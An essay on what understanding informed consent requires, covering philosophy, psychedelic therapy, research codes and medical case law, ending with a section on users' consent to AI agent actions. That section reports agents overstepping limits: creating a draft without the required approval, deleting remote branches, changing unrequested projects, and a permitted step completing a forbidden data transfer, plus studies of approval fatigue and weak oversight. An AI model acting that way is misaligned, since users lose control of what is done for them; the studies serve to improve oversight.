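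The principle covers only some facts, and it is unclear whether these include the main risks. Under Dougherty's Absolute Position Principle, a man may be too drunk to consent to a tattoo even though he chose to get drunk. By analogy, choosing not to learn of a grave risk wouldn't make Ellen's consent valid.

But Ellen can learn the risks at any moment by asking, whereas the drunk man can't sober up at will. Her position for deciding arguably includes this access, which the trapped refugee never had. That is a reason to let people waive more than Dougherty's account of the refugee suggests, as long as they know there is something serious to ask about. If Ellen thinks knee surgery can't go badly wrong, she has no reason to ask and hasn't chosen to be ignorant of the danger.

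### The novice diver

Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle covers people who try to understand a fact but can't. If the consent-receiver has carried out her duty to disclose the fact, the consent-giver can sometimes assume the risks of not understanding it, and his failure to understand then doesn't invalidate his consent. This principle, too, applies only to some facts.

The obvious objection is that people can't assume a risk they are unaware of. Players of contact sports accept the risk of brain damage because they know that a blow to the head can cause it. Dougherty contrasts them with a novice scuba diver who doesn't know that pressure increases with depth. She therefore can't know about the dangers the pressure creates, so it seems that she can't agree to bear them.

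Dougherty replies that a person can know that there is a risk, and roughly how large it is, without knowing what it consists of. A doctor may fail to explain a drug's side effects but still convey that minor ones are likely. An instructor could tell the diver that going too deep might kill her, even if she can't follow an explanation of how. If she dives anyway, she has taken responsibility for what she doesn't know about the mechanism.

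This works only for someone who realizes they have missed something. Miguel, who was sure the experimental vaccine was safe, couldn't assume the risk of being wrong, because it never occurred to him that he might be. The depression patients couldn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related proposal by Keren and Lev that consent remains valid if people know they have understood poorly and therefore withhold judgement.

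On Dougherty's account, people cannot assume responsibility for failing to understand the main risks or the alternatives. If they could, the Assumed Risk Principle would remove the requirement to understand them.

### When nobody knows the size of the risk

Dougherty's reply to the diver problem depends on somebody knowing roughly how large the danger is, but nobody knows this when researchers first give a drug to people. Animal tests provide some guidance, though a drug that is harmless to animals may still injure people.

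Most bioethicists nevertheless accept consent to such trials, and they treat undiscovered risks very differently from risks that a researcher hides. The volunteer can know that no one can reliably estimate the odds, and that the worst outcomes include death. In this respect he is better informed than the patient who had a radium enema in 1900, who may well have believed that his researcher's list of dangers was complete.

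The usual warning that "there may be unknown risks" gives a volunteer little idea of how much is unknown, because it is equally true of a drug that millions of people have taken. A researcher could give a better idea by saying that nobody has ever taken the drug before, or that twelve people have taken it for a week.

### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

A different sort of ignorance might remain even if researchers discovered every risk. The philosopher L. A. Paul described it in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core values or preferences. She uses "transformative experience" for one that is both.

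Her most vivid example is a chance to become a vampire. People who have never been vampires can't know what it is like, and someone who now loves sunbathing and eats no meat would have very different tastes afterwards. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Looking after a niece doesn't teach people what it is like to have a child of their own, and becoming a parent often changes what people care about.

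Paul's argument is about rational choice. In standard decision theory, an option with a 70 percent chance of one outcome and a 30 percent chance of another has an expected value of 0.7 × v₁ + 0.3 × v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are how good the outcomes would be for the person choosing. The main difficulty with an untested drug is that nobody knows the probabilities, but someone considering a transformative experience may know the probabilities and still be unable to fill in the values. Paul thinks people estimate how good it would be to live through an outcome by imagining it, which they can't do if the experience would be transformative. They also don't know whether to judge the outcomes by the preferences they have now or the ones they would have later.

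Edward Jacobs applies this to treatment with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*. Patients often report that the boundary between themselves and the world dissolved, and that words can't describe what this was like. Some studies also report lasting changes in people's values and personality. Jacobs argues that patients can't know about these effects beforehand in the way they would need to to decide whether the treatment is right for them, so they can't meet the requirement of understanding.

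He thinks statistics about former patients don't solve the problem. Even if no vampire ever regretted becoming one, that would offer little reassurance, because vampires judge the change by vampire values. Someone who wants no children might learn that parents are more satisfied with their lives, but if she had a child for that reason, she would be setting aside her own preferences on a question where they matter a great deal.

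Jacobs thinks informed consent has two functions: it prevents doctors from doing things to patients without authorization, and it helps patients make choices that fit their values. He allows that a better consent process might fulfil the first function for psychedelics, but thinks it can't fulfil the second. If consent is valid when it releases a doctor from a duty, his argument leaves open that patients can validly consent to psychedelic treatment, even though they can't work out beforehand whether it suits them.

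### Villiger's reply

The ethicists Smith and Sisti had earlier proposed warning patients about the experience with statements such as "You may feel a sense that you have lost yourself". They thought such a warning was enough for consent, because people validly agree to marry, move house and start new jobs without being able to fully imagine what will follow.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, accepts their conclusion but not their comparison. Relationships change people gradually, so there is time to reconsider, and someone who dislikes a new city can leave it. A single psychedelic session can change a person in ways that are hard to reverse. The experience is also harder to imagine. A future parent has some clues from earlier sleepless nights and from caring for other people's children, but nothing in ordinary life resembles losing the sense of self.

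He argues that patients can nonetheless know what they need to know: that they want to change their condition, and that the treatment is an effective way to do so. Someone who has been depressed for years may want the treatment precisely because it could help her see things differently. She can judge that this change fits her present values even if she cannot picture the session.

This is convincing for patients who are very unwell, but dissatisfied patients can still get worse, so they also need evidence that the treatment usually helps and seldom does serious harm. Such evidence was limited when Villiger wrote. He counted two published phase 2 studies of psychedelics, and the first phase 3 study had begun only in January 2023. When a volunteer joins one of these trials, the researchers are still trying to find out whether the treatment works.

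Villiger has also defended the validity of consent to any treatment whose outcome people can't fully anticipate. He points out that people can sometimes rehearse part of a transformative outcome. For example, some people who feel that one of their legs doesn't belong to them, and want it amputated, tie the leg up and use crutches. He also cites a study in which people predicted their feelings about transformative experiences about as badly as their feelings about ordinary ones. If consent to ordinary treatment is valid despite such poor predictions, it is unclear why consent to transformative treatment should not be. But he notes that better reasoning might improve predictions about ordinary experiences, while predictions about transformative ones lack information that only the experience itself can supply.

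Like Jacobs, he distrusts regret rates as evidence. A rate may be low only because the treatment changed people in ways that made them glad they had it, and it may be high because people understood a risk, took it and were unlucky.

He mainly argues that a patient can understand that she is facing something she can't imagine. If the doctor discusses this openly, the patient knows about the gap in her knowledge and can decide to take the chance. Stopping her would be paternalistic, even if it were done to protect her autonomy.

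He also argues that doctors can't have a duty to convey what nobody can convey, so their failure to convey it doesn't prevent consent. This is less persuasive, because the same reasoning would make the refugee's thumbs-up valid. The better explanation is that the psychedelic patient knows there is something she can't grasp, while the refugee doesn't know that anything is missing.

### Responses to Villiger

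Villiger's general argument drew several published commentaries, including Fyfe and Lanphier's *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025) and Janhonen, Kähönen and Räsänen's *Informed Consent and Transformative Experiences in Psychedelic Therapy* (2025). Jacobs (2025) still holds that informed consent may not be the best tool for psychedelic treatment. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine in general, where patients face these decisions with clinicians who have more power and expertise.

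*Transient or transformative* (2026) questions whether a psychedelic session changes people as directly as both sides suppose. It argues that the session only begins the process, and that lasting change requires the patient to work through the experience afterwards while sober. If so, she has some control over how she changes, and her consent beforehand doesn't have to cover the whole change. This is reassuring about changes in values, but not about the session itself, which may be terrifying and which she can't simply stop. Villiger adds that psychedelics are thought to leave people more suggestible for some time, which could reduce their control over how they interpret the experience.

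The argument against consent has also been applied to other decisions. *Can unpredictability undermine consent* (Sakr 2025) discusses Joona Räsänen's claim that abortion is a transformative experience. On Paul's account, becoming a parent is one too. If an unimaginable outcome made consent invalid, a pregnant woman might be unable to validly consent either to an abortion or to the medical care that would help her have the child. It is hard to believe that she could authorize neither. This suggests that Paul has identified a limit on how well people can choose, not a general limit on what they can consent to.

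### Three kinds of ignorance

These cases involve three kinds of ignorance, and each calls for a different remedy. Someone may not know a fact, may be unable to imagine an outcome, or may be unable to follow an explanation. A man who can imagine paralysis may not know that his back operation could cause it. A woman who has been deaf from birth may know the failure rate of a cochlear implant and follow the explanation of how it works, yet have no idea what hearing is like. Another patient may be told about the risk of paralysis but be unable to make sense of the percentages.

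The man who doesn't know about the risk needs someone to tell him, and the man who can't follow the percentages needs a simpler explanation. Neither would help the deaf woman much. She might learn something from people who gained their hearing as adults, but she can't fully know what hearing is like until she experiences it.

The four views differ on which of these gaps a person can have and still give valid consent:

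| What the person lacks | Understanding-required view | Fair-disclosure view | Minimal-understanding view | Main-risks view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact she chose not to hear | Valid if the fact is immaterial, or if she knowingly left the decision to someone else | Valid if the offer to explain was genuine | Valid if she knows what act she is permitting | Valid for details; doubtful for the main risks |
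| A fact nobody has discovered | Valid if she knows there may be such facts, though some versions struggle to explain why | Valid | Valid | Valid if ignorance of undiscovered facts doesn't count against her |
| The ability to imagine an outcome | Disputed | Valid | Valid if she knows what others will do to her | Valid if she knows roughly how good or bad it could be |
| The ability to follow an explanation | Invalid if it concerns material facts | Valid after fair efforts, at least when the risk is low | Valid unless it concerns the act itself | Valid if she still grasps the main risks and alternatives |

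Defenders of the view that valid consent requires understanding can interpret "substantial understanding" in two ways, which is why the view is disputed for outcomes a patient can't imagine. If it means grasping the material facts, a patient can understand psychedelic treatment by knowing what may happen, how often, and that she can't imagine what it will be like. If it means being able to compare the outcomes by her own values, she can't understand the treatment, and Jacobs is right. Faden and Beauchamp's account fits the first reading better, because it requires a person to understand what she is authorizing, not to know whether it will suit her.

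On any of these views, a doctor who cannot describe part of a treatment must still disclose the rest. For example, a doctor can explain in plain words that a psychedelic session has known risks to mental health and that the therapist may want to touch the patient during it.

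## What ethics codes and courts require

Research codes generally demand more understanding than the law on medical treatment does. If Ellen's surgeon asked the hospital's lawyers whether she could operate, they would mostly want to know what she had told Ellen. If a researcher asked an ethics committee whether she could enroll a volunteer, the committee might say that she must first make sure he has understood what he was told.

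### Research codes

In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten principles for experiments. *The Nuremberg Code* says a volunteer should have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision. It spells this out as a list of what he must be told first, such as the experiment's purpose, length and methods. It doesn't cover a volunteer who is told all of this but doesn't understand it. But it makes everyone who directs or helps to run the experiment personally responsible for ascertaining the quality of his consent, which seems to require more than reading out a list.

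The Belmont Report, written by an American commission in 1979, says that investigators should take more care to check understanding as the risks become more serious, and that oral or written tests are sometimes suitable. The text, which the US health department (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, accepts that a volunteer might sensibly join without fully understanding a procedure, but says that volunteers should clearly understand the range of risk and that they are free to refuse.

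CIOMS, an international council of medical science organizations, published its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* in 2016. Under the guidelines, researchers may obtain consent only after confirming that the person adequately understands the material facts. The commentary is stricter because it requires whoever obtains consent to ensure adequate understanding of "the information provided", which includes details such as the researcher's institutional affiliations. CIOMS also prefers leaflets of no more than two or three pages, while the form that Emanuel and colleagues rewrote had 21 pages.

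The Declaration of Helsinki, the research code of the World Medical Association (WMA), has the strictest wording. Before asking for consent, a physician must ensure that a potential participant has understood the information, including who is funding the study. The WMA kept this requirement when it revised the Declaration in October 2024, and the new text also calls for plain language. In *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024), the WMA's working group proposed replacing "subjects" with "participants" out of respect.

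American regulations do not require researchers to check that volunteers have understood what they are told. The Common Rule (*45 CFR § 46.116*, 2019), which governs most federally funded research on people, requires researchers to give volunteers the information a reasonable person would want, in language they can understand, and a chance to discuss it. Since a revision in 2017, consent must begin with the key information most likely to help someone see why they might or might not want to join, presented in a way that makes it easier to understand.

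HHS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have drafted guidance called *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*. It recommends what key information to include and how to organize it, according to the *National Law Review*, and the FDA's text has a chapter on facilitating understanding. Separate American guidance on electronic consent suggests comprehension questions but doesn't require them.

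Nobody can ensure that another person understands something. CIOMS acknowledges that many people in every culture don't readily understand placebos or randomization, and in the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled, only about half of participants understood them. A strict reading of Helsinki would have excluded the rest from any trial that used placebos or randomization. "Ascertaining" is more realistic, because a researcher can find out whether someone has understood even when she can't make him understand. If he hasn't, the CIOMS wording implies that she must not accept his consent.

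The codes do allow some ignorance. A trial might test whether volunteers are taking their pills, and telling them about the tests could change how they behave. CIOMS says researchers should normally ask volunteers to agree not to be told the purpose of some procedures until the study ends. These volunteers know that something is being withheld, just as the psychedelic patient knows she can't imagine the session. The Belmont commission accepted similar arrangements only if the researchers hid no more than minimal risks.

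### Battery and negligence

A patient who agreed to an operation without knowing its risks might sue for battery or for negligence. Battery is intentionally touching someone without their consent, and she needn't prove that it injured her. For negligence, she must prove that the doctor failed to take reasonable care, for example by not mentioning a risk, and that this failure led to her injury.

A patient needs little understanding for her consent to defeat a claim in battery, as the English case *Chatterton v Gerson* (1980) shows. A woman with chronic pain agreed to injections near her spine and lost the feeling in one leg. She argued that her consent was invalid because the doctor hadn't explained this risk. The judge held that a patient's consent is real once she knows in broad terms what the procedure is and agrees to it. A claim that the doctor should have told her about a risk belongs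 in negligence.

This is close to Millum and Bromwich's requirement that people understand what they are permitting, and its boundary is unclear in the same way. The Brooklyn patients knew they would get an injection. Whether they knew the nature of the procedure depends on whether "injecting cancer cells" describes the act itself or only a reason to worry about it. Reading it as a description of the act seems much more natural.

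Courts sometimes accept even less. Mary O'Brien joined a line of women on an emigrant ship and held out her arm to the surgeon, who vaccinated her. She later sued the steamship company for assault. In 1891 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the surgeon could rely on her behaviour, whatever she had privately felt. By the same reasoning, the patient who thought he was answering a question about traffic might well lose in court if he then sat still for the needle. Millum and Bromwich would say he never consented, so on this point the law is closer to Miller and Wertheimer's view.

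The difference between the two claims mattered a great deal in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when a neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on his back in 1959. Canterbury testified that Spence hadn't told him about any danger. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. At trial, Spence put the risk of paralysis at about one percent and said that mentioning it would be bad medicine because it might frighten patients away from necessary surgery.

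The time limits for Canterbury's claims began to run when he turned twenty-one, and he sued about two years later. He had one year to sue for battery and three for negligence, so only a negligence claim was still possible. The court didn't separate the two as clearly as the English judge later would. It accepted that uninformed consent doesn't authorize an operation, which suggests that Canterbury could have claimed battery if he had sued within a year. Most American courts have since treated undisclosed risks as a matter of negligence, although Pennsylvania continued to treat them as battery in surgical cases.

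### The doctor's effort and the patient's grasp

The Canterbury court observed in a footnote that lawyers use "informed consent" both for consent that rests on the patient's understanding and for the doctor's duty to inform the patient. It warned that the label makes the patient's comprehension seem decisive, when the issue is what the doctor did. According to the court, a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met the duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, "may not fully grasp it".

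The judges didn't expect this to leave many patients uninformed, because they thought that nearly anyone could follow a plain explanation "at least in a rough way". Studies of comprehension suggest that this was optimistic, though most tests measure more than a rough grasp. The judges also required doctors to volunteer any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, because a patient may be too confused, overawed or ashamed to ask.

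In *Al Hamwi v Johnston* (2005), an English judge held that clinicians must take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that a patient has understood, but don't have to ensure it. He couldn't see how they could ensure it without cross-examining the patient. The case concerned a pregnant woman with a family history of disability who left a consultation believing that amniocentesis carried a 75 percent risk of miscarriage, when the risk was about one percent. She declined the test and had a child with a serious chromosomal abnormality.

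In 2015, the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and of small build, and her obstetrician hadn't mentioned a roughly 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. This happened, and her son was left severely disabled. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients are aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. In a passage quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, it said the aim of the doctor's dialogue with the patient is "to ensure that the patient understands" her condition and her options.

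This is consistent with *Al Hamwi*, because the dialogue aims at understanding but the duty is one of reasonable care. A surgeon can take reasonable care to prevent infection and still have a patient who gets one. The more practical change is that a doctor can't meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail and collecting a signature. The court also accepted that a patient may say she would rather not discuss the risks, which would help Ellen's surgeon. The Common Rule has no such exception for research volunteers.

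The High Court's decision in *Mordel v Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) shows what reasonable care can involve. Edyta Mordel, whose first language was Polish, accepted screening for Down's syndrome at her first appointment with a midwife. A month later, a sonographer asked whether she wanted the screening and recorded that she had declined. Her son was born with Down's syndrome. Mr Justice Jay found that Mordel hadn't understood the question. He observed that someone who speaks English fairly fluently may not understand it equally well, and that people in emotional situations don't always take in what they hear.

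Mordel won her case. According to Weightmans' *Mordel v Royal Berkshire and the objective of informed consent*, the judge held that the sonographer should have checked that the midwife had discussed the screening with Mordel, that Mordel had received the official leaflet, and, by asking a few brief questions, that she understood what the screening involved and was for. Barry Nilsson's *Informed consent for Down’s syndrome screening* reports that merely asking whether she wanted the screening was inadequate because a patient might be perplexed by the question. The duty is still to take reasonable steps, but a doctor can no longer be sure of meeting it just by explaining clearly.

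Mordel's case was about refusal, which philosophers tend to think requires less understanding than consent. The case is compatible with that view. Nobody suggested that the sonographer should have screened her against her apparent wishes. Her "no" was enough to make that impermissible, but the hospital could still be at fault for not finding out whether she meant it.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court clarified which alternatives a doctor must discuss, as i-law's *Consent to treatment* explains. If a doctor judges that only four of ten possible treatments are reasonable, she needs to discuss only those four, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support her judgment. A patient can therefore be told everything the law requires and still not hear of an option he would have preferred.

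### Testing the ability to understand

English law looks directly at the patient's mind when there is doubt about whether she can decide for herself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can't make a decision if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, she is unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information;
- retain it long enough to decide;
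- use or weigh it;
- communicate her decision.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. A patient who could understand an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts as able to understand.

The Act tests an ability, so Miguel, who was certain that the experimental vaccine was safe, would presumably have passed.

Taken together with the law of battery, this means that a patient must be *able* to understand the consequences of an operation for her consent to count, but she needn't *actually* understand them. The best explanation for this odd result is that the capacity test determines whether she or someone else makes the decision. An able patient who has misunderstood should get a better explanation and still make the decision herself.

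### Proposals to require comprehension

Some legal scholars want the law to require more. Pope would extend minimum thresholds from research to treatment, and also asks what should happen to patients who fall below them. Koch (2024), in *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, proposes making comprehension a separate legal requirement alongside disclosure.

Koch argues that patients can't really choose between options whose implications they don't understand. If the law took comprehension into account, she thinks, doctors would have a reason to describe the best and worst cases in plain terms, or to ask patients to repeat explanations back. She also considers attention to comprehension a matter of fairness. In one review she cites, 10 of the 19 studies that looked at education linked less schooling to lower comprehension, so a rule that requires only disclosure is likely to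 serve the least educated patients worst.

She adds that doctors are quicker to doubt a patient's capacity when he rejects their advice. If they knew he had understood it, they would have more reason to accept that his refusal reflected his own values. This is a good argument for checking understanding. She also suggests that patients who understand might agree with their doctors more often, but this is a weaker argument, since consent would be just as important if they agreed less.

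Under Koch's requirement, a court could ask either whether the patient understood or whether the doctor ensured that she did. Koch prefers the first test because the second is easier to confuse with disclosure and would require a court to decide both what the patient understood and what the doctor did about it.

The first version is hard on doctors, who could be liable even when a patient nods and answers every question correctly but privately believes something else. It would also depend heavily on what injured patients say afterwards. For a similar reason, the judges in Canterbury's case wouldn't let the outcome depend on a patient's testimony that he would have refused the operation, because that is little more than a guess and his injury may bias it. Testimony that "I never understood" is open to the same doubt. Memory also fades, and Canterbury's trial took place nine years after his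 operation.

Doctors might also respond by getting patients to sign a statement that they have understood, which would prove very little, or by avoiding patients who seem confused. Avoiding them would harm the people Koch most wants to help. She admits that comprehension is hard to measure reliably, but replies that the present rule has bad effects too, because doctors who fear being sued disclose so much that patients can't take it in.

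The objections are much weaker against a duty to take reasonable steps to check whether patients understand. A court can find out whether a doctor asked a few questions, much as it can find out whether she mentioned a risk. Mordel's case shows that judges can enforce such a duty without new legislation. CMS's *Clinical negligence* reports that the court treated checking whether patients fully understand as a fundamental principle of the modern National Health Service.

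The law elsewhere has not moved steadily in this direction. In 2017 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that surgeons must hold the consent conversation themselves, partly because they can't otherwise be confident that the patient understands the risks. In 2021 the state's legislature let surgeons delegate the conversation to qualified colleagues. In a 2026 decision on care homes, which Wells criticizes, the UK Supreme Court went further in the opposite direction by accepting consent to confinement from people who lack the capacity to decide about it.

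### How the rules compare with the four views

| Rules | What the person must understand | What the doctor or researcher must do | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code | Enough for an enlightened decision | Tell them a list of facts and ascertain the quality of consent | Understanding-required |
| Belmont Report | The information, especially the range of risk | Ascertain understanding, with more care as risk rises | Understanding-required |
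| CIOMS guidelines | The material facts | Ascertain understanding | Understanding-required |
| Declaration of Helsinki | The information | Ensure understanding | Understanding-required, in its standard form |
| Common Rule | Nothing specified | Explain clearly and allow discussion | Fair-disclosure |
| Battery | The procedure, in broad terms | Get the patient's agreement | Minimal-understanding |
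| Negligence in *Canterbury* | Nothing specified | Make a reasonable effort to convey material risks and alternatives | Fair-disclosure |
| Negligence in *Montgomery* and *Mordel* | Nothing specified | Take reasonable care to inform and, where needed, to check | Fair-disclosure, with a duty to check |

None of these rules closely matches the main-risks view. Negligence law covers many of the same facts, but it requires doctors to disclose them and doesn't make consent depend on patients understanding them. Battery and negligence law together look more like Millum and Bromwich's theory, which requires little understanding from the person consenting and a lot of disclosure from the other party. But Millum and Bromwich think a hidden risk can invalidate consent, whereas English law usually treats the consent as valid and lets the patient claim compensation.

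None of these rules is evidence of what makes consent morally valid. If Canterbury had recovered perfectly, he would have had no negligence claim over the undisclosed risk, because the court required the risk to materialize and injure the patient. But if he would have refused the operation had he known about the risk of paralysis, his consent was invalid on all four views, and Spence wronged him regardless of the outcome. An injured patient can also lose her case if she would have refused the treatment but a prudent person in her position would have accepted it.

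The codes err in the other direction, by requiring more than valid consent needs. A researcher breaches the Declaration of Helsinki if she enrols a fellow physician without checking that he has understood, even if he knows the study as well as she does and his consent is plainly valid.

These mismatches aren't necessarily faults, since courts need rules they can apply years after an injury, and doctors need to know in advance what the law expects of them. Similarly, drink-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol because the police can measure it, although drunk driving is wrong because it endangers other people. Someone who believes that valid consent requires understanding can therefore think that *Al Hamwi* was rightly decided, and a defender of the fair-disclosure view can't show that she is wrong by citing *Canterbury* alone.

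## What people understand when they approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools on someone's behalf, for example to read a user's email, edit her files or book her a taxi. Before certain steps, it pauses and shows her a prompt with buttons to allow or deny the action. A surgeon normally asks for consent once, but an agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon. The user is the consent-giver, and the natural consent-receiver is the company that supplies the agent, unless software can itself owe people duties.

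### What an approval prompt leaves out

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the programming agent Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Some agents also let users answer requests in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. One was Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless, but someone who picks that setting will reasonably assume the agent has done nothing if she has seen no prompt.

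Even when a prompt appears, it usually describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request is false, but if the user approves it, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows despite the user's instruction to send only the totals.

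This user resembles Vincent, who expected a much thinner needle. The user reasonably takes "report.csv" to mean the totals. He also drew the distinction between totals and rows himself, so it is hard to dismiss as a detail like the colour of Freya's car. Even on the minimal-understanding view, his click arguably doesn't give valid consent, because he doesn't know what he is permitting.

Vague instructions cause similar problems. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine, and he probably had not given permission to delete the remote ones.

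Asking for consent only once, at the start, would make these problems worse. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, that one-off consent suits tasks with many steps badly. An agent trying to book a table may give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a booking and move on to another, leaving the address with the first. But they also expect asking about every decision to fail, because people would click out of habit, as they do with cookie banners.

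### Four displays of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and showed each of them one of four displays, with 20 people per display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total) about requests involving email, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken the user's restrictions.

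The plainest display showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but highlighted the relevant earlier steps and connected them to the pending one in a short summary. In the invoice case, the summary began with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The volunteer still had to notice that this broke the user's instructions, because the summary didn't include that.

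| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Linked summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

People who saw the linked summary were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones than people who saw the short description. They approved 31 percentage points fewer of the unsafe requests and only 6 points fewer of the legitimate ones. They also took twice as long and rated the work as much more demanding.

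Nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. It is much less certain that organizing the facts helped. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the linked summary. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for factors such as task type and length, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have made no difference. The 5-point gain in comprehension was just as uncertain.

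The summary didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. The numbers are small, but these are the cases where one would most want a summary to work.

Two features of the experiment probably made the displays look more helpful than they are. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert, whereas in ordinary use nearly all requests may be harmless. The summaries were also correct, and a user who trusted a mistaken summary could be worse off than one who had to read the log.

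### What experienced users think they understand

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about the agents they use. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, and 24 percent said they partly did. But almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

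The two results aren't directly comparable, because the survey respondents picked from a list while the interviewees talked for half an hour or more. In the survey, 73 percent reported full understanding and about 63 percent doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed to do, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents must have reported both. People can fully understand that a tool is unreliable, but the overlap suggests that some of them counted a limited understanding as full. Nobody tested what they knew, so the 73 percent measures confidence, which was a poor guide to understanding among patients too.

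Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. (Some gave more than one answer.) 77 percent looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges than at others.

Reading a request carefully doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the reader expects. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. A second gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The agent stayed within the access it was given, but the interviewee hadn't agreed to the changes to the other projects.

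### Approval fatigue

People who see similar prompts over and over stop paying close attention to them, a pattern Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

Published approval rates are very high. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts, and later put the figure at 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give no approval rate for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but they say that users approve commands "without fully understanding the consequences" because they lack expertise, are tired, or both.

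A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a user who checks each one carefully will still approve 97 percent of the total. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having spotted any danger.

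A better test is to insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

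Anthropic was promoting the automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and may have cared less and got bored sooner than ordinary users would. But a dangerous command was no harder to read after fifty prompts than after five, so if people missed it more often, the most likely reason is that they had stopped reading the commands.

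In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many Claude Code users, and OpenAI offers a similar one. Someone who uses such a check no longer consents to each step. At most, she has authorized the company's software to decide for her, much as Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to authorize a physician to make her treatment decisions. That authorization is valid only if she knows she has given it, and leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence that she knows.

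### Clear prompts and extra actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including handling email and a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

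One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to them, including all seven extra ones. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

When the prompt for an extra action appeared, the first group approved it 40 percent of the time, the second 46 percent and the third 67 percent. The third group had written their own rules, but 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan can't say why this group approved more often, because the prompts they saw depended on the rules they had chosen. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

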